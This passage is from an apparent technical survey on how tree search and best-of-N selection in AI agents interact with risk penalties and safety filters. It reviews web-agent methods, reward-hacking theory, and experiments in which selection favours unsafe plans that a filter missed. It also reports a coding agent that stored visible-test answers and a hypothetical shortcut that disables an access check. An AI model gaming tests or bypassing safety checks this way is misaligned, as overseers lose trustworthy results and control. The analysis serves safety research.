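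An action's risk penalty could depend partly on how easily the action can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) gives actions a graded reversibility score instead of a yes or no. But reversibility does not measure severity. Permanently deleting an empty test file matters little, while turning off a hospital's alarm for a minute could be fatal even though the agent can turn it back on.

#### Searching in a copy

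A resettable copy avoids most of these problems. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a file system that gives each branch of a search its own view of the files. The system copies a file only when a branch first changes it, so creating a branch takes less than 350 microseconds regardless of the original directory's size. If the search rejects a branch, the system discards its changes. If the search accepts a branch, the system writes its changes to the parent and invalidates the sibling branches.

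The search still needs a safe rule for choosing which branch to keep. By default, Wang and Zheng's software library keeps the first branch to commit, so a dangerous shortcut can be kept because it finishes first. The same can happen when LATS stops at its first success. The library also offers a best-of-N pattern that commits the highest-scoring branch, and a penalised value could serve as the score.

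The copy covers only files, so discarding a branch does not undo its network requests. The team proposes holding external actions in a buffer until the search commits to a branch. This would stop a rejected plan from sending an email, but it would also prevent the search from receiving a reply. If the next step depends on that reply, the search has to predict it or stop.

### WebOperator

Many websites have no copy, so an agent has to explore the live site. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, December 2025) presents a best-first search for this setting, designed on the assumption that some web actions are irreversible. GPT-4o proposes and scores the actions.

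WebOperator scores candidate actions before executing them. The language model turns the task into a checklist of subgoals, then estimates how far each proposed action would advance them. The search proposes up to three actions at each step but executes only one, so it makes far fewer live changes than a search that executes every candidate.

#### Safe and destructive actions

The method divides a website's state into a temporary part, such as scroll position and open menus, and a persistent part, such as server data and cookies. *Safe* actions change only the temporary part or move to another page. *Destructive* actions change the persistent part, even if the user asked for the change, such as posting a comment. The remaining classes are terminating actions, which end the task, and invalid actions, which would cause an error.

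A quick check before execution looks for destructive actions. It treats links as safe and flags most buttons, except those that are disabled, open a pop-up, or have labels such as "back", "search" or "refresh". It also flags pressing Enter after filling in a field. It flags nothing if the user is not logged in, although many sites let visitors submit public forms without an account.

After the browser executes an action, WebOperator runs a second check on the requests the browser sent. Browsers normally use GET requests to fetch data and POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE requests to change it. WebOperator treats an action as destructive if it produced any of the last four types.

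The second check judged only about 37% of the actions flagged by the first to be destructive, so the first check is cautious. This figure does not measure how many destructive actions the first check missed.

It also works only if the request type reliably indicates whether an action makes a lasting change. Some sites use POST for ordinary searches, which would count as destructive. Others log the user out through a link that sends a GET request. Such a link would pass both checks, even though Dihan and colleagues list logging out among the actions that permanently alter the environment.

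#### Deferral and re-rooting

The search normally tries safe actions first and leaves destructive ones until no safe action remains in its queue. This reduces the chance that it will make a lasting change on a path it later abandons.

However, if the queue in the published algorithm exceeds its size limit or contains more than one destructive action, the search can take a destructive action from the top of the queue while safe ones are still waiting. The experiments used a limit of four and added up to three actions per step, so the queue could exceed the limit by the second step.

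After a destructive action, WebOperator marks all earlier states as invalid, empties the queue and continues the search with the current state as the new root of the tree. Re-rooting keeps the search from returning to a state that no longer exists, but it doesn't repair the damage. If the action deleted a record, the new tree starts from a website without that record.

When the queue is too long, the search also discards every destructive action except the one with the highest reward. Dihan and colleagues reason that executing one destructive action resets the tree anyway, so the others no longer matter. But the choice of which one to keep matters for safety. In the data job, saving the repaired configuration and switching off the access check both make lasting changes. If their rewards were 0.80 and 0.95 respectively, the search would keep the shortcut and discard the repair. Ranking them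 by penalised value with λ = 2 would keep the repair, provided the risk estimate was right.

#### Backtracking in a parallel tab

To return to an earlier page, WebOperator rehearses the route before giving up its current position.

1. It opens a parallel browser tab and loads the nearest *checkpoint*, a page with its own address that looks the same after a refresh.
2. It replays the few actions needed to get from there to the target state.
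3. Along the way, it compares the page with the version it stored on the first visit, concentrating on the element the next action needs and the elements around it.
4. If they differ, it closes the tab and stays where it was. If everything matches, it continues in the new tab.

Replaying actions in a parallel tab protects the page in the original tab but not the server, since both tabs normally share a login and reach the same data. If both checks for destructive actions have missed one, the replay could execute it again, and the page comparison could detect the change only afterwards. Dihan and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they describe the parallel tab as a reliable backup for when those checks fail.

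#### What the experiments measured

The team added the components one at a time on 155 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites.

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Several candidate actions, no tree search | 54.84% |
| With basic tree search | 51.61% |
| With destructive-action handling and checkpoints | 51.61% |
| With the action-selection heuristic | 58.71% |
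| With parallel-tab backtracking | 60.00% |

After destructive-action handling and checkpoints were added, the agent still completed 80 tasks in total, with four more on the Reddit-like site and four fewer on the map site. The map site is read-only, so destructive-action handling probably didn't cause the loss there, but checkpoints or chance could have.

The selection heuristic brought the total to 91. It defers destructive actions but also includes rules about when to end a task, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

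None of these figures measures safety. An agent can complete a task after deleting the wrong record, or fail without harming anything. The appendix adds success rates on real websites and an analysis of failed tasks, but no measure of harm avoided. The paper counts destructive actions on each simulated site, but it does not compare these counts with those of an agent without the safeguards, or record which changes were unwanted. WebOperator may well prevent harm, but its experiments do not show how much.

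### WebRollback

*WebRollback* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the search to the language model. The agent follows one path on a live website. After each action, the model judges the new page and decides whether to continue or go back. To go back, it chooses an earlier step, and the browser loads the address saved at that step.

This gave better results than Koh and colleagues' best-first search and switched between states less often. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B on one set of live websites, full task success rose from 39.8% to 44.3%, and the average number of switches fell from 5.3 to 3.2. Each task took about 12 steps. At the hypothetical 0.5% risk per action, 12 actions would have a 5.8% chance of causing irreversible harm, compared with 63% for 200 expansions.

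But the model judges each action after executing it, and reloading an earlier URL restores very little. If the agent had switched off the access check, going back to the previous page would leave it off. WebOperator would probably detect the change and reset its tree, whereas WebRollback would continue as if the earlier state had been restored. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that payments and emails need special handling and leave this to future research.

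### WebATLAS

*WebATLAS* (Cheng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) moves the search out of the live website. Its agent has a *cognitive map*, a store of transitions that each record a page, an action and the page that followed. To look ahead, the agent proposes several actions, looks up their outcomes in the map and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. A language model scores the resulting trajectories for progress and risk, including whether an action is destructive and whether the agent could recover from it. The agent then executes the first action of the best trajectory.

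Because some recorded transitions are unreliable, the method discounts each trajectory's value V by the uncertainty U of every step:

discounted value = V · (1 − U₁) · (1 − U₂) · …

Three steps at 10% uncertainty each reduce a trajectory's value from 0.90 to about 0.66. Multiplying in this way makes the search cautious when values are positive, but a penalised value can be negative, and then multiplying raises the value of uncertain plans. A plan worth −1.0 with a single step at 50% uncertainty rises to −0.5 and ranks above a well-understood plan worth −0.6. A designer who combined the two methods would have to subtract a margin for uncertainty instead of multiplying.

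Looking ahead this way executes nothing, so the look-ahead itself avoids irreversible actions, as Cheng and colleagues say. But the map comes from an earlier stage, when a group of agents explored the website with instructions to cover as much of it as possible. If they explored a live shop, they could place real orders while learning that orders are hard to cancel. The approach moves much of the risk to that earlier stage, where a designer can limit it by using a test site or by exploring once and reusing the map for many tasks.

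The map is also incomplete. When the agent looks up an unexplored transition, it gets a generic placeholder instead of a prediction. If the explorers avoided dangerous buttons, the map will have no record of what those buttons do.

On 165 WebArena tasks, the summarised map raised success from 47.9% to 57.4%. Adding a planner and look-ahead together raised it to 63.0%, so the contribution of look-ahead alone is unclear. The team did not measure side effects, but recommends that future evaluations penalise them.

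### When the simulation is wrong

Besides leaving the live system untouched, a simulated search can reject every candidate action and generate new ones. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) notes that earlier agents simulated their options but still had to execute one, even if all were bad. Its method returns the predicted problems to the language model, which then proposes new actions. In the data job, these could include a harmless repair that the first set of candidates lacked.

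All of this depends on how accurate the predictions are. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested three language models as simulators of websites and desktop software. The models correctly chose which of two pages would follow an action 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they wrote out a whole procedure, only 50% to 65% of their plans matched how the software worked. Giving them the relevant tutorial raised this to between 85% and 95%. These are older models, but their lower accuracy on whole procedures than on single steps matters for any search that looks far ahead.

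Harm can result whether the world model underestimates or overestimates risk. A leak that it fails to predict adds nothing to the shortcut's penalty. If it wrongly predicts that restarting the job will lose data, the repair looks dangerous and the search may choose the shortcut instead. Running the restart in a live search would show that it is harmless. Searching over many simulated plans also favours those whose risk the simulator underestimates.

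Even a perfect simulator helps only if the agent consults it and interprets the result correctly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents test actions in an exact clone of their environment, in tasks such as navigation and moving objects. Some agents used the clone in fewer than 1% of cases, and most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with access to it. The study measured task success, not harm, but its results are a reason to have the search procedure run the simulation before every risky action instead of leaving that choice to the agent.

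## How search selects the errors in the risk estimate

In the data job, the search chooses the repair once λ passes 1.5. If the estimator returns a risk of 0.02 for the shortcut instead of the true 0.10, that threshold rises to 0.15 / 0.02 = 7.5.

A search compares many plans and keeps the one with the highest score, which favors plans whose risk the estimator has underestimated. The more plans the search scores, the more likely it is that the chosen plan scored highest because of an error.

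Suppose the language model proposes several variants of the shortcut, each switching off the access check with a different command. Each has a task value of 0.95 and a true risk cost of 0.10. The risk estimator is right on average, but each estimate contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. At λ = 2, a variant beats the repair only if its estimated risk is below 0.075, which is 2.5 standard deviations below the true cost.

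| Variants scored | Chance that at least one beats the repair |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 100 | 46% |
| 500 | 96% |

The estimator is equally accurate in every row. Raising λ to 3 would help a great deal here, because a variant would then need an estimate five standard deviations too low, and 500 variants would produce one only about once in 7,000 searches. That protection depends on large errors being extremely rare. If the estimator mistakenly assigns a risk of 0 to one command in a hundred, 100 variants will include at least one such command 63% of the time, and no value of λ penalises it.

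The errors also have to differ between plans. If the estimator underestimated every plan's risk by the same amount, scoring more plans would not change the result.

### The best of many scores

In auctions, this effect is called the *winner's curse* because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth. The size of the overestimate depends on how the errors are distributed. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the largest of K independent Gaussian errors with variance v grows roughly as √(2v·ln K). That is about 3.3 standard deviations for 256 candidates and only 4.7 for 65,536.

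Other kinds of error can be much worse. Bakshi and Bose (2026) prove in *Goodhart in the Planner* that when a search picks one of N candidates, the winner's error can exceed the average error by up to √(N − 1) standard deviations, or about 16 for 256 candidates. The winner's error approaches this limit when one candidate carries nearly all the error, for example when the estimator fails to recognise one command but scores the many others correctly.

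Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the best-known demonstration with language models in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023). They treated one reward model as the true measure of quality and trained other reward models on its preferences. When best-of-N selection used one of these imperfect copies to choose a response, the response's true quality rose and then fell as N grew.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analysed the shape of that curve. Rank all possible responses by score, so that u runs from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let q(u) be the true quality at rank u. The best of N independent responses then has an average true quality of

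f(N) = ∫ q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The selected response's average rank is N/(N + 1), which is 0.5 for one response, 0.95 for 20 and 0.99 for 100. When N is large, its average quality therefore depends almost entirely on true quality at the very top of the ranking. For example, suppose a response at rank u has true quality q(u) = u − 0.9u²⁰. True quality then rises with the score until about the 86th percentile and falls to 0.1 at the top. The average quality of the selected response is 0.46 at N = 1, 0.65 at N = 5, 0.50 at N = 20 and 0.24 at N = 100.

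Under Khalaf and colleagues' theorem, f either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, so quality can keep improving, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline throughout. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but only two of these four shapes end in a decline.

The theorem is also too strong as stated. The function q(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰ meets its conditions, yet f changes direction twice, rising to 0.55 at N = 4, falling to 0.45 at N = 26 and then rising towards 1. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with N. The conclusion holds when q changes direction at most once, as in the example with u²⁰.

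In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the score equal to true quality except at the top of the ranking, where higher scores meant lower quality. The quality of the selected response still fell eventually, because when N is large enough, the selected response comes from the part of the ranking where the score is wrong. A risk estimator that is accurate on nearly every plan can fail in the same way if it greatly underestimates the risk of a few plans with high task values.

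### Safety hacking

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) examines selection after a hard filter. A safety model first removes the candidates it classifies as unsafe, and best-of-N selection then returns the remaining candidate with the highest score from a learned reward model. *Safety hacking* occurs when the selected candidate passes the safety model but is unsafe. In the terms used for the data job, this is a missed unsafe choice.

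Wachi and colleagues divide the failure into two stages. *Contamination* is the presence of unsafe candidates among those that pass the filter. *Amplification* is the extra chance of selecting one of them because the reward model ranks it highly. A filter that passes very few unsafe candidates can still lead to frequent failures if those candidates tend to have the highest scores.

#### The condition on reward tails

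Choose any score t. For a single draw, let a be the probability that the candidate is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let b be the same probability for an unsafe candidate. If no safe candidate that passed scores above t and at least one unsafe candidate does, the selection must be unsafe. With N independent draws, the probability of this is

(1 − a)ᴺ − (1 − a − b)ᴺ

This lower bound on the probability of safety hacking holds for any choice of t. In the simplest case, 1% of draws are unsafe candidates that pass the filter and outscore every safe one. Setting t to the highest safe score gives a = 0 and b = 0.01, so the failure rate is at least 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, at N = 100 and at least 99% at N = 500.

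Search can select an unsafe candidate even if some safe candidates outscore some unsafe ones. As N grows, the probability of selecting an unsafe candidate approaches 1 if there is a rising sequence of scores t for which N·a, the expected number of safe candidates scoring above t, shrinks to zero while N·b, the expected number of unsafe ones, grows without limit. Unsafe candidates must therefore eventually far outnumber safe ones among the highest scores that the selection can reach. In statistical terms, the learned reward has a heavier upper tail among the unsafe candidates.

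A safety model can be accurate on average and still let search select an unsafe candidate. In a case that Wachi and colleagues construct, unsafe candidates that pass the filter make up a share ε of draws, and the root-mean-square errors of the safety model and the reward model are both proportional to √ε. If ε is 0.001, the safety model's error is at most about 0.03, yet with about 3,000 draws the search selects an unsafe candidate 95% of the time.

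They also simulated a toy problem in which 39% of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The safe candidates that passed had a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the errors in the learned reward were five times as large for the unsafe ones. As N rose from 1 to 8,192, the rate of safety hacking rose from 0.023 to 0.9996, and the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20.

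The larger errors explain the reversal. Among 8,192 draws, about 3,200 safe candidates and only about 80 unsafe ones pass the filter, but the best unsafe candidate typically scores about 2.6, compared with about 1.5 for the best safe one. When Wachi and colleagues chose at random among the candidates that passed, the failure rate stayed close to its starting value, so a larger pool alone did not cause the reversal.

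#### The language-model experiment

The effect was smaller in real models, and its direction depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues used 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses and drew 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3 and used a separate classifier, from HarmBench, as the ground truth for which responses were unsafe. They ranked the same filtered responses with two reward models.

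| Reward model | Unsafe selections at N = 1 | Unsafe selections at N = 256 | No safe response had passed | An unsafe response outscored the safe ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns divide the failures at N = 256 by cause (they do not add up exactly because of rounding). The two reward models used the same candidates and filter, so the difference between 13.4% and 6.8% comes entirely from how they ranked the responses that passed. More search made unsafe selections more common with Beaver and less common with Skywork.

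Even with Beaver, amplification added only 4.3 percentage points to a failure rate that was already 9.1% without any selection, so the filter's own errors mattered more than the search in this experiment. Beyond 256 responses, Beaver's failure rate might have kept rising, and Skywork's might have stopped improving. With a second filter, ShieldGemma, Beaver's failure rate also rose, but by less. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that the HarmBench classifier makes mistakes too, so some of the measured failures may be the classifier's errors rather than the filter's.

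#### From a filter to a subtracted penalty

The bound still applies when a penalty replaces the filter, because it requires only that the draws are independent and that the highest-scoring draw is selected. The score is now the penalised value, so a is the probability that a draw is safe and has a penalised value above t, and b is the probability that it is unsafe and has a penalised value above t. An unsafe selection becomes certain if unsafe plans dominate the highest penalised values. The measured rates do not carry over, because a penalty changes the ranking.

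A penalty can do better than a filter when the estimator detects only part of a risk. Suppose a filter removes any plan with an estimated risk above 0.05, and the estimator gives the shortcut a risk of 0.02. The shortcut passes, its risk no longer counts, and its value of 0.95 is higher than the repair's 0.80. A penalty with λ = 10 reduces the shortcut's value to 0.75, so the search chooses the repair.

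If the estimator returns the correct 0.10, the filter has the advantage, because it removes the shortcut whatever λ would have been.

A large λ also magnifies errors in the risk estimates for safe plans. If the estimator wrongly gives the repair a risk of 0.02 as well, then at λ = 10 the repair's value falls to 0.60, below the shortcut's 0.75.

### A weighted safety score for robot actions

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested selection with a subtracted penalty in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It controlled a simulated robot arm in 60 cases, such as putting an apple on a plate without touching nearby obstacles or a person's hand. They ran each case ten times.

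At each decision, the model proposed N short movements of five control steps. A verifier, which was itself a physics simulator, predicted the result of each movement and gave it the score

0.5 × safety score + 0.5 × task score

The task score measured progress towards the goal and ranged from −1 to 1. The safety score was 0 if the simulator predicted no violations and fell to −1 as predicted violations accumulated. The robot carried out the movement with the highest total. Because the two scores had equal weight, the movements rank exactly as they would under a penalised value with λ = 1.

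Khattar and colleagues could control the verifier's errors precisely. One of the three imperfect verifiers added random errors to the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres along each axis. The other two simulated an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. A perfect verifier used the same scoring rule and predicted the movements without error.

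| Selection | Tasks completed safely | Episodes with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One movement, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, errors in object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Best of 75, arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Best of 75, arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% |

With a perfect verifier, choosing among 75 movements cut the robot's violations by more than half. With the three imperfect verifiers, violations still fell on average, to 9.1%, but verifier errors removed about four-fifths of the improvement.

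In some settings, more candidates made violations more common. On the hardest tasks near a person, with the verifier that simulated too strong a response, raising the number of candidates from 30 to 75 increased violations from 10% to 18% and cut safe completion from 82% to 70%. In a repeat with 18 runs per case instead of ten, violations rose from 13% to 20%. On a task with a banana, going from 5 to 50 candidates raised violations from 40% to 80%, but this was only an increase from four episodes to eight.

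Khattar and colleagues chose these settings after seeing the results because the effect was strong in them, so the settings show what can happen but cannot be used to estimate how often it does. Some other curves fell and then recovered, and a similar reversal on a group of obstacle tasks was weaker in the repeated runs.

#### Counting the missed choices

The team also separated accepted unsafe choices from missed ones. For the verifier with position errors, they applied a hard filter to saved decisions, keeping only the movements predicted to be safe, and selected the one with the highest task score. Any unsafe selection was therefore one the verifier had missed. The number of decisions with a missed unsafe choice rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75.

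Some of the 66 additional missed choices may come from difficult decisions that were counted only with the larger set of candidates. At N = 5, the team left out 268 decisions because they had no movement that the verifier predicted to be safe. At N = 75, there were no such decisions.

The other two verifiers do not have this problem, because Khattar and colleagues counted the missed choices in episodes that actually used the weighted score. As N grew, missed unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly, while the total number of decisions varied by less than 1%. These counts come from 400 episodes of up to 40 decisions each, so missed choices were still rare per decision.

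Missed choices rose even though the violation rate across all cases fell slightly. Having more candidates presumably made it easier to avoid the violations the verifier predicted, but also created more chances to select a candidate the verifier had misjudged.

Raising the safety weight would not have prevented any of the missed choices, because each of those movements already had a predicted safety score of 0, the best possible.

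### From best-of-N to tree search

The results from Wachi and colleagues and from Khattar and colleagues concern candidates drawn independently at each decision. The proofs by Wachi and colleagues would also cover an agent that samples complete plans independently and keeps the best one, but not beam search or MCTS, where earlier scores influence which candidates come next. Wachi and colleagues suspect such methods could amplify filter errors more strongly, but did not test this.

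#### Why tree search might amplify errors

A tree search expands the plans that score well. Suppose the estimator does not recognise one command for switching off the access check and gives it a risk of 0. In best-of-N selection, the resulting plan is one candidate among many. A tree search can expand that plan repeatedly because of its high score, with the language model proposing further steps each time, until a large part of the tree consists of plans that begin with the same command and share the same error.

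This selection also makes an estimator's published accuracy less informative. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives a guarantee for adaptive search only if the evaluator remains calibrated given the search history. An estimator that misses 4% of unsafe plans overall could miss most of the unsafe plans that the search reaches, because the search favors plans with low estimated risk.

If the estimator instead overstates the risk of opening the configuration file, the search may abandon that safe route before it finds the repair. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) reports this problem with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step and discards the rest. The paper compares beam search with drawing the same number of complete solutions independently, counting the problems for which each method produced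 at least one correct solution.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, beam search led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution, but it had fallen behind by 16 solutions. On MATH, a harder set, it was behind at four solutions with one type of verifier and trailed by about 20 points at 32. In 77% to 89% of that verifier's failures, the search had generated a partial solution that could have led to the right answer, then discarded it. These results come from older models with only seven billion parameters, and they measure correctness, not safety. But the mechanism does not depend on the subject, because a search that permanently discards a good branch cannot recover it by exploring other branches further.

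#### Why averaging might dampen errors

MCTS compares first actions by their average score over many simulated runs. If 50 runs are split evenly among five first actions, MCTS chooses the action with the highest ten-run average. One plan with a wrongly low risk estimate then affects the choice much less than it would in best-of-50 selection, which picks the plan with the single highest score.

How much averaging helps depends on whether the errors are shared. If each of m scores has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error in their average has a standard deviation of

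σ · √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/m )

Averaging ten independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, reduces the standard deviation to 0.32σ. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, it falls only to 0.74σ, and at ρ = 1 averaging changes nothing. Plans that share a first action often share the same error. If the estimator misjudges the risk of the command that switches off the access check, it will probably misjudge every plan that begins with that command.

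MCTS also gives more runs to branches that look good, so the average for an action gives extra weight to later steps whose risk the estimator has underestimated. Some designs don't average over later steps at all. Koh and colleagues' best-first search keeps the highest-scoring state it has found, and some backups pass up only the best child's value. Koh and colleagues do average 20 answers from the model for each state, which reduces random variation in its judgment but doesn't correct a mistake it makes every time.

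#### Tests with coding agents

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, by running an LLM agent's tree search with a risk penalty, increasing the search budget and counting the unsafe choices that the penalty misses. The closest evidence with LLM agents comes from programming, where the score is the share of visible tests that a program passes.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from writing a JSON parser to building an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features. The gap between the two pass rates shows how much the visible score overstates the program's quality. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests.

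Each agent worked with three search methods. One was AIDE, a tree search that keeps expanding the highest-scoring program. Another improved a single program in sequence, and the last did the same but kept the best version so far. The results do not clearly favour or condemn tree search:

- With Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three methods.
- With Codex, AIDE gave the best hidden-test score, and keeping the best version so far gave the largest gap.
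- With OpenCode, AIDE gave the largest gap.

Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the most severe cases often became worse. This is consistent with a search that exploits its score, but an agent that tried to make the features work together and failed would also produce a gap. Zhao and colleagues did not test a risk penalty, and a program that fails hidden tests does not necessarily harm anyone.

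#### Tests with robot planners

Bakshi and Bose measured the effect of search strength more directly. Their planner controls simulated robots using a reward model trained on choices that people or a program made between pairs of movements. At each step, the planner samples 256 action sequences near those of a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour. It scores each sequence, takes a weighted average of them all, and carries out the first action of that average. A "hard" search gives nearly all the weight to the top-scoring sequences, whereas the scores have no influence if the weights are uniform.

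They also tried the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples action sequences, keeps the best, and samples again around those. Its most relevant similarity to tree search is that earlier scores determine where CEM samples next. The table gives the true reward the robot earned.

| Task and source of the labels | Uniform weights | Hard search | CEM | Hard search with the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
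| Open a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 852 | 504 | 260 | 1,090 |
| Open a drawer, 300 human labels | 852 | 216 | 129 | 1,090 |
| Slide a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,051 | 436 | 68 | 1,139 |
| Two-legged runner, 2,000 crowd labels | 233 | 262 | 423 | 980 |
| One-legged hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 418 | 356 | 195 | 396 |

On the drawer and plate tasks, hard search with a learned reward did much worse than ignoring the scores, and CEM did worse still. CEM was the strongest optimiser when it had the true reward, so its failures came from the learned reward. The version of CEM in the table also adds a bonus for sequences that several reward models disagree on, but CEM's performance still collapsed on the arm tasks without that bonus and with the same computing budget as the other planner. Adaptive search can therefore amplify errors more than a single round of selection.

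This does not always happen. On the two-legged runner, CEM did better than hard search. On a task with a window, hard search raised the true reward from 295 to between 375 and 392. The hopper did slightly worse under hard search than with uniform weights even when the planner used the true reward, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and missed later falls.

Across settings of the same task, true reward stayed close to a curve of the form a·d − b·d², where d measures how far the search has moved the choice away from uniform weights. Gao and colleagues used the same measure, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for language models. With the learned reward, as d increased, true reward rose and then fell for the two walking robots, fell from the start for the drawer and plate tasks, and rose throughout for the window task. These patterns match three of the four shapes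 that Khalaf and colleagues described.

Bakshi and Bose's good results for uniform weights show that ignoring a bad score can be safer than following it. They don't support the argument that averaging protects MCTS, because Bakshi and Bose averaged the robot's movements, whereas MCTS averages the values of simulated runs. No one has yet tested whether the backup in a tree search dampens errors in a risk estimate.

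Ordinary accuracy checks did not predict the failures. The reward model trained on 300 human labels agreed with 97% of the held-out labels, but under hard search the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The model trained on 500 synthetic labels agreed with 88%, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward among the planner's candidate action sequences. By contrast, the hopper scores had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true reward on the labelled data, but 0.66 on the planner's candidates.

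The human labels failed because the person could not rank 55 of the 300 pairs, which looked too similar. When Bakshi and Bose filled in the correct order for every pair, hard search opened the drawer in six runs out of ten. It never opened the drawer when the labels covered only the pairs that the person had decided, even with all of those in the correct order. A planner near a good solution has to choose between nearly identical movements, and the labels did not cover those choices.

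The same gap could exist for the risk estimators that an agent search would use. Lin and colleagues measured DreamGuard's miss rates on recorded trajectories. A search would instead give it similar plans, some of which the search had reached only because their earlier risk scores were too low. To measure its miss rate on those plans, a designer would have to collect the plans that the search ranks highest, at the budget it will actually use, and have someone judge them without seeing the estimator's scores.

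## What can be added to a penalty, and how well it works

A designer who knows which high-ranking plans the estimator misjudges can retrain it on them. Retraining will leave some errors, and even an accurate estimator does not help if the penalty weight λ is too small. Other additions change which plans the search can rank, how it chooses among them, when it searches, or whether it can stop. Researchers have tested these additions mostly on puzzles, chat responses and simulated robots. No published experiment seems to have combined any of them with both a risk penalty and an LLM agent's tree search.

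### A hard filter before ranking

A filter that removes every plan with an estimated risk above 0.05 rules out accepted unsafe choices above that limit, whatever λ is.

Khattar and colleagues show that a filter can miss the same unsafe plan as a penalty when both use the same risk estimates. Suppose the penalised search picks an unsafe plan with an estimated risk of 0. No other plan with an estimated risk of 0 can have a higher task value, or the search would have picked that one instead. A filter that keeps only plans with an estimated risk of 0, then ranks them by task value, will therefore pick the same unsafe plan. To catch it, the filter needs information that the risk estimator lacks, such as a record of what the agent has permission to change.

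Filters also remove good plans. If the estimator wrongly gives the repair a risk of 0.06, the filter discards it and, in a tree search, every plan that continues from it.

#### Pruning on noisy scores

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-CF*, measured how often a search discards good branches when it keeps only the highest-scoring ones. A language model scored the possible next cities in route-planning problems with 50 cities. When the best next city was not the nearest, keeping the top four candidates discarded the best city 64.4% of the time, and keeping the top six did so 39.1% of the time. Keeping four discarded the optimal route at some point in all 24 problems.

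These figures use the average of 16 scores per candidate. Averaging did not improve the best city's rank, which was 5.11 with either one score or 16, because the model kept making the same mistakes.

The team also gives an example from a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8. A language model scores three possible next positions at 82, 80 and 76. Only the one scored 76 leads to a solution (8 ÷ 8 = 1, 7 − 1 = 6, 4 × 6 = 24), but a search that keeps the top two discards it.

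PAC-CF instead keeps every candidate whose score is close enough to the top score. Suppose each score can be wrong by up to L, even after averaging. Two equally good plans can then score 2L apart, so the search can safely discard the lower-scoring plan only if the observed gap is larger than 2L. Errors can also shrink a real gap by 2L, so the true values must differ by more than 4L to guarantee a large enough observed gap. If L is 0.05 in the data job, they must differ by more than 0.20. The repair at 0.80 and the shortcut at 0.75 are much too close for the search to discard either permanently.

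Since L is usually unknown, PAC-CF sets its threshold from experience:

1. It runs the original search on a set of calibration tasks and records the scores at every decision.
2. A verifier then identifies the candidates that led to a correct solution.
3. At each decision with such a candidate, PAC-CF calculates how far the best of them scored below the top candidate. It keeps the largest of these gaps for each task.
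4. It sorts the gaps from the n tasks and uses the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 tasks, this is the 95th smallest.

On a new task of the same kind, there is at least a 95% chance that this threshold keeps at least one correct branch at every such decision. The guarantee covers only the decisions the original search would have faced, and pruning can lead the search to different ones.

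Across three task types and five search methods, PAC-CF cut model requests by 6% to 9%. Task performance rose by 1.1 points with a budget of 100 requests, but by 0.2 points with a budget of 500, which is too little to distinguish from chance. With a different model as evaluator, the change in performance ranged from −0.62 to +0.08 points.

None of these tests measured safety. To provide it, the calibration would need a different verifier, one that accepts only plans that are both successful and safe. If the verifier accepts any plan that makes the data job pass, switching off the access check counts as a correct solution, and the threshold may keep that shortcut in the search while the repair is discarded.

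### Softer selection and recalibrated weights

Instead of always taking the top score, softer selection picks each candidate with a probability proportional to

exp( β · score / σ )

where σ is the typical spread of scores and β sets how strongly the search favours high ones. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N.

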